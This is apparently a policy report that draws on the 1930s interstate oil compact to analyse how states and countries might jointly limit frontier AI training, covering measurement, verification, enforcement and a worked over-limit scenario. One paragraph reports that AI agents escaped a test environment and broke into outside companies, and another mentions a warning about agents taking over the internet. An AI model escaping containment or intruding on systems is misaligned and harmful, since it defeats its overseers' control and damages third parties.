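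In 1935, a compact was a milder choice than federal control of oil, and the oil governors mostly wanted Washington to do less. In 2026, the main federal alternative to state AI regulation has been lighter regulation, so a compact that capped training would be the more intrusive choice. Governor JB Pritzker called for more federal action when he signed the Illinois law, telling reporters that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

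The 99 to 1 vote does not show that Congress would consent to a compact, because a senator can oppose a ban on all state AI laws without wanting three states to set a national ceiling on training. Still, inaction by Congress helps states that choose parallel laws, since those laws depend more on Congress not blocking them than on its approval.

A serious incident could change the position. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities. According to CSIS, the White House then briefly considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release. In June it settled for a voluntary system, but it also used export controls to block non-citizens' access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This suggests that officials would act if they saw a threat to national security, but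 that they would use federal powers before they considered giving new powers to the states.

Support from the companies could also matter, and several of their leaders have called for slower development. A company that wanted to slow down but feared losing ground to its rivals might prefer a binding limit to a voluntary one. It would probably ask Congress for a national limit first and turn to the states only if Congress refused.

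The most plausible opening is a bargain over preemption. Democrats who want to protect stricter state laws could accept national rules on audits and incident reports in return for a clause giving Congress's advance consent to interstate compacts, as the 1934 crime act did. The clause could let states agree on training limits stricter than the federal minimum, perhaps with an expiry date and a federal veto, which the congressional subcommittee had wanted for oil in 1935. The House could pass this in 2027, but it would still need the Senate's approval and either the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto.

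## How the compact's design would carry over to limits on frontier AI training

Governments with the legal power to limit frontier training together would still need a unit of measurement, an estimate they all trusted, a reason to hold back and a way to deal with holdouts. The table compares the main parts of the oil system with their closest counterparts in AI. The parallels with oil, here and below, are this report's inferences from the two histories, not the views of the people cited on AI.

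| Part of the oil system | American states | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| The barrel | Training operations, or a test of capability | The same |
| The Bureau forecast | None, though a federal testing centre could supply one | None, though national AI institutes could supply one |
| State limits on output | None; three states have reporting laws | No agreed limit |
| The Connally Act | None; federal policy discourages strict state laws | Chip export controls, which do not depend on a training limit |
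| Texas | California, home to most of the leading American developers | The United States, with China some months behind |

### Counting operations or measuring ability

A barrel of crude was the same size in every state, so regulators could add up and compare output. The closest equivalent in AI is training compute, the number of operations that computers perform to train a model. A government can limit it before a training run starts, and an inspector can check a company's reported figure against the number of chips and the hours they ran.

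Compute measures an input to training rather than the capability of the resulting model. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. California, New York and Illinois set their legal threshold at 10²⁶, so some of the most capable models of 2026 may not count as frontier models under those laws, and a joint cap at that level would not have restricted them.

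A cap on the final training run would also miss the experiments that come before it. Companies use a lot of computing power on these experiments, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* If a company's experiments lead to a method that needs half as many operations, a run at the limit would produce a model that would previously have needed twice as many operations as the limit allows.

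OpenAI has proposed limiting the result instead. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model splits text into fragments and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so either can be calculated from the other.

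According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct fragment of text rose from about 37 percent to 47 percent. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would adopt common limits on such measurements and would not pass each limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

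Kaplan replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had serious drawbacks as a limit. It covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for good answers. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same loss, near 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the capability index Anthropic uses. If governments capped only loss, companies would put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. Oil producers in East Texas responded to limits similarly, by drilling extra wells.

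The scores are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic each test their models on their own private code. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that models split text differently. Suppose two models give a line of code the same probability, for a total loss of 8. If one splits the line into ten fragments and the other into eight, their average losses per fragment are 0.8 and 1.0, although they predicted the line equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would still be testing on different code.

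Mowshowitz thinks comparing one company's models with each other is enough to begin with. That may work for a company pacing itself, but governments need to compare one jurisdiction with another. They would have to agree on a common test and keep it secret from developers who might train for it.

Loss still has an advantage over compute as a measure, because it reflects improvements in training methods. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal comment that Mowshowitz quotes. An agreement between governments would probably work best with both kinds of measure. Inspectors can check compute without relying on the developer's own tests, and they can use capability scores to decide when to lower the compute limit. If each training operation becomes twice as effective, a limit of 10 units has to fall to 5 to have the same effect.

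### An estimate that rivals would trust

The Bureau of Mines forecast demand for oil, but a similar forecast for AI training would restrain nobody, because the leading companies want more computing power than they can get. Whoever set the common figure would instead have to estimate how capable models can become before people lose the ability to monitor them, which is much harder than estimating gasoline use.

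For American states, the most likely source is the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS reports that the center has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. Like the Bureau, it has no stake in whether a company trains in California or New York. But China would be unlikely to see an American agency as neutral. The think tank IFP recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop guidelines and verification methods together, which could give them a figure that no single government controls.

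Outsiders can already follow AI progress to some extent. The research group Epoch AI combines test results into a capability index, and found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4. Governments can use such an index to see how capable models have become, but only after the training is over.

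Learning about a training run in progress requires someone inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, as some banks do with government supervisors. Anthropic has given METR this kind of access. The Bureau had only the figures that oil companies chose to send, so an AI forecaster could have better access than the Bureau did.

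### What a jurisdiction gains by holding back

The oil states gained income and tax revenue as soon as they restrained output together. A government that limits AI training gets no such financial gain, and it may lose data centres, jobs and tax revenue. Its benefit is a lower risk of disaster, which it shares with everyone else.

Suppose a cap would cost a jurisdiction $10 billion in lost investment and reduce the expected damage from AI by $100 billion worldwide (the numbers are invented). A state that would suffer 3 percent of the damage gains $3 billion, so the cap leaves it $7 billion worse off. A large country that would suffer 25 percent gains $25 billion, so it ends up $15 billion better off. Countries therefore have a better reason than states to act, at least if the training stops instead of moving elsewhere.

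Developers might gain something closer to what the oil producers gained. If they all slowed down together, each could sell its current models for longer and spend less on replacing them. This is one reason to be wary of letting them set the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was ahead. A limit on everyone would tend to protect the leading company, whatever its motives. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, as the oil producers found in 1929.

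A company that slows down alone mostly falls behind its competitors. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, with 1,134 signatures at its launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in Communicate Online, *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma. Two landowners racing to pump from the same oil pool face the same dilemma.

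Anthropic's own conduct suggests how strong the pressure is. In November Amodei proposed a law under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Anthropic then adopted a 14-day wait for itself. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) linked that decision to pressure from investors. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company will give up something for safety without a law, but Anthropic's 14-day wait was less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei had proposed.

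Fear can motivate AI companies to limit training when money doesn't. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had felt the incident "viscerally" and that it had made the company pause training. But fear fades if nothing else goes wrong, whereas oil sales gave the states a reason to cooperate every month.

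### A training run can leave

When Texas limited oil production, the unpumped oil stayed in Texas, and producers could usually sell it later. A state that stops a training run keeps no such reserve, and the company can rent computers in another state and train the same model there, taking its spending with it. A state that caps training is therefore in a worse position than an oil state under prorationing, and is more like a landowner under the rule of capture who waits to drill while neighbors drain the oil.

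Training could move to a good deal of other computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of the world's roughly 16 million AI chips at the end of 2025, counting each chip by its power relative to Nvidia's H100. Google and Meta held much of the rest and train leading models of their own, so not all of the remaining capacity is spare. Even so, a limit that bound only the three specialised companies would leave out more than three-quarters of the chips.

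Moving training to another country is harder than moving it to another state. A new data centre needs a great deal of electricity and takes a long time to build, and a national government can restrict what its companies do abroad. An American state has much less power over what a company does in another state. A state rule on what a company sells would probably be more useful than one on where it trains, because the company would still have customers in the state after moving its computers.

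### What could do the work of the Connally Act

The Connally Act worked because hot oil had to cross state lines, where federal officers could watch for it. A frontier developer likewise depends on chips and paying customers, and a government could cut off its access to either.

Between countries, restricting chips is the more effective way to limit AI training. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes the chief executive of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on chip shipments and had never been money. He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

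But the export controls restrain China whether or not it limits training, while the Connally Act stopped only illegal oil. A chip rule on the same model would let a country buy chips only while its developers kept to an agreed limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Controls that stay in place whatever China does give it no reason to limit training. But if the United States offered chips in return for restraint, China could use them to train larger models if the agreement failed. The Connally Act carried no such risk, because selling legal oil did not make Oklahoma a danger to Texas.

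Access to customers is easier to make conditional. A group of states or countries could ban the sale of any model trained above their common limit. This ban would be harder to enforce than the one on hot oil, which officers could seize, because seizing one copy of a model does little if the developer has others. But a developer needs sales to pay for its next model, and it can't easily hide a service that millions of people use.

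The federal government would have to change direction before it could play this role for American states. CSIS notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 advised federal agencies to limit AI funding for states with burdensome rules. The lawsuits and threats over broadband money came later. Amodei, like Representative Trahan, wants federal AI law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. The Connally Act sent federal officers to enforce states' oil limits, but a federal minimum would not do the same for a state with a stricter AI limit.

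The federal government does have the means to enforce limits on AI companies. The export controls of June 2026 forced Anthropic to suspend Mythos and Fable for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Washington never restricted oil producers so abruptly in peacetime. But the officials who restricted AI companies were acting on their own view of the danger and had no state limit to enforce.

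### Who is large enough to lead

Texas produced enough oil to affect the price by itself. California has a larger share of the leading AI developers than Texas had of the oil, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters there. But it has less control over them, because developers can train models in other states. OpenAI uses a large data centre in Abilene, Texas, and xAI built one in Memphis, Tennessee. California can still reach developers through their offices and customers in the state, so a sales ban there would matter more than one in Illinois. But it cannot act as a balancing state, because training less in California would not offset a more dangerous model trained elsewhere.

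Among countries, the United States is the obvious candidate. Brookings says the best Chinese models are several months or more behind the American ones, and that the main constraints are chips and capital. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in keeping its Chinese rivals behind, says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power.

A lead of several months gives the United States a little room to slow down first. Suppose China is six months behind, American developers produce two generations of models a year, and every waiting period delays the next generation by its full length. A 60-day wait would then set American developers back four months a year, and a 90-day wait would set them back six, erasing the lead within a year unless China slowed down too. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since Amodei's proposal bars a company only from using the new model to improve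 later ones. Still, the United States would have to bring China into an agreement fairly quickly or end its slowdown.

Amodei would start with democratic countries and approach authoritarian ones later or at the same time. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as he believes, governance must extend beyond one coalition, and it suggests a United Nations process on verification. The oil compact partly supports this criticism. It worked without California, but California's producers were limiting their own output. A coalition without China would have no assurance that China was limiting its own training. A worldwide process could take years, though, and the two countries that matter most could talk to each other first.

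### One jurisdiction 40 percent over

Suppose jurisdictions A, B and C ask a neutral institute how much frontier training they can safely allow next year. It suggests, say, 100 units of 10²⁶ operations each, and divides them according to how well each jurisdiction can supervise its developers. C's developers then exceed C's suggested share by 40 percent, as Illinois oil producers exceeded the estimate for their state in September 1939.

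| | Estimate | Actual training | If A and B cut to offset C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| C | 20 | 28 | 28 |
| **Total** | **100** | **108** | **100** |

A and B first have to find out whether C exceeded its estimate of 20. If they are judging from outside and their measurements can be wrong by half in either direction, a reading of 28 could mean anything from 14 to 42, so they cannot disprove a claim by C that it kept to 20. If evaluators inside C's companies can measure the total to within 5 percent, the true figure lies between 26.6 and 29.4, which rules out that claim. C might also get the same result as 28 units while using only 20, if its developers learn to get 40 percent more from each operation. A and B could detect this only by testing the models.

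A and B could cut their own training by 10 percent to bring the total back to 100. In oil, this would have restored the price. In AI training, it would do much less to reduce the danger, which depends heavily on the most capable model as well as the total. If C used its extra 8 units to turn a planned run of 10 into a run of 18, the resulting model would be just as capable whether A used 50 units or 45. The cuts would also put A and B further behind.

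They could instead exceed their own estimates by 40 percent, which would raise the total to 140 and effectively end the agreement. Or they could do nothing. That might be reasonable if C's models passed every safety test, but their own developers would ask why they should keep waiting.

If C's own law allows 28 units, a rule like the Connally Act would not prohibit them. Penalties would then require A and B to enforce the common estimate, which C may never have agreed to be bound by.

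Suppose A and B threaten to close their markets to C's developers, who expect $6 billion from the extra training and earn $15 billion from customers in A and B. The threat deters the developers only if they think A and B are more than 40 percent likely to carry it out. They may well think the chance is lower, since hospitals and businesses in A and B would lose the use of C's models. If they put it at one in four, their expected loss is $3.75 billion and they go ahead. A could also withhold chips, but C would still have the ones it had already bought.

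Timing matters more for AI training than for oil. Oil regulators could check output slowly, because a well that had pumped too much could pump less later. Training less later would not usefully offset an oversized training run, because by the time other jurisdictions complain, the developer has the model and may be using it to build the next one. The jurisdictions would therefore need advance notice of large runs and some power to delay them.

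The institute must then choose C's estimate for the following year. If it follows recent use, as the Bureau of Mines followed recent trade, C's estimate rises to 28 and C is rewarded for ignoring the previous estimate. If it keeps the estimate at 20 until C shows that it can monitor more capable models, C has a reason to improve its supervision. This is the strongest argument for tying the estimate to safety milestones, as Pachocki proposes for companies, instead of to past use.

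### A voluntary start or binding terms

A voluntary arrangement could begin soonest because no legislature has to ratify it, and governments can learn whether they trust each other's figures before relying on them heavily. *Pacing the Frontier* called on Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it did not ask for an immediate slowdown. IFP suggests that the United States use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, and Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* also called for the subject to be on the agenda for the September 2026 talks.

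The loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic show how sharing can spread. Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's data would show competitors where it stood, and Anthropic published its own twelve days later. This is a small example, but oil regulators built trust similarly, by sending one another their orders and reading the same federal forecast. Companies can also help turn voluntary practice into law. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would build on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, an approach it called "reverse federalism", according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

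Critics think voluntary limits will be too weak to matter. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of greatest danger, so the waits would add up to 84 days. OpenAI's plan for common limits is looser still. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

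Some company leaders accept that voluntary commitments are not enough. Mink reports in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wants them to become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies enforce. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that he and Altman have also called for an international body that could slow development if necessary.

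Researchers have drafted a binding international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the number of operations used in training, track AI chips and verify what their owners do with them. It would also prohibit research towards superintelligence, because better methods could defeat the cap, but people could go on using current AI applications. The drafters accept that this would be costly for industry and financial markets. Their plan fills most of the gaps in the oil compact, but the two governments would have to allow more inspection than either has accepted so far. Technology might make that inspection easier to accept. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, amodo argues that good verification would let both countries slow down without having to trust each other, and cites nuclear agreements as a precedent.

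The choice between the two approaches depends largely on how much time is left. The oil states had time to try again after their 1931 agreement failed. Amodei warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. If he is even roughly right, governments may get only one attempt, and a few years spent comparing figures would be a poor use of it.

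Governments could still start with the parts that need no treaty, such as a common test, advance notice of large training runs and evaluators inside the companies. But they should agree at the same time on the penalties for a violation and when those penalties begin. Before the first results come in, no government knows whether it will be the one that is 40 percent over the limit. Afterwards, that government would know, and would have a strong reason to refuse to agree to penalties.
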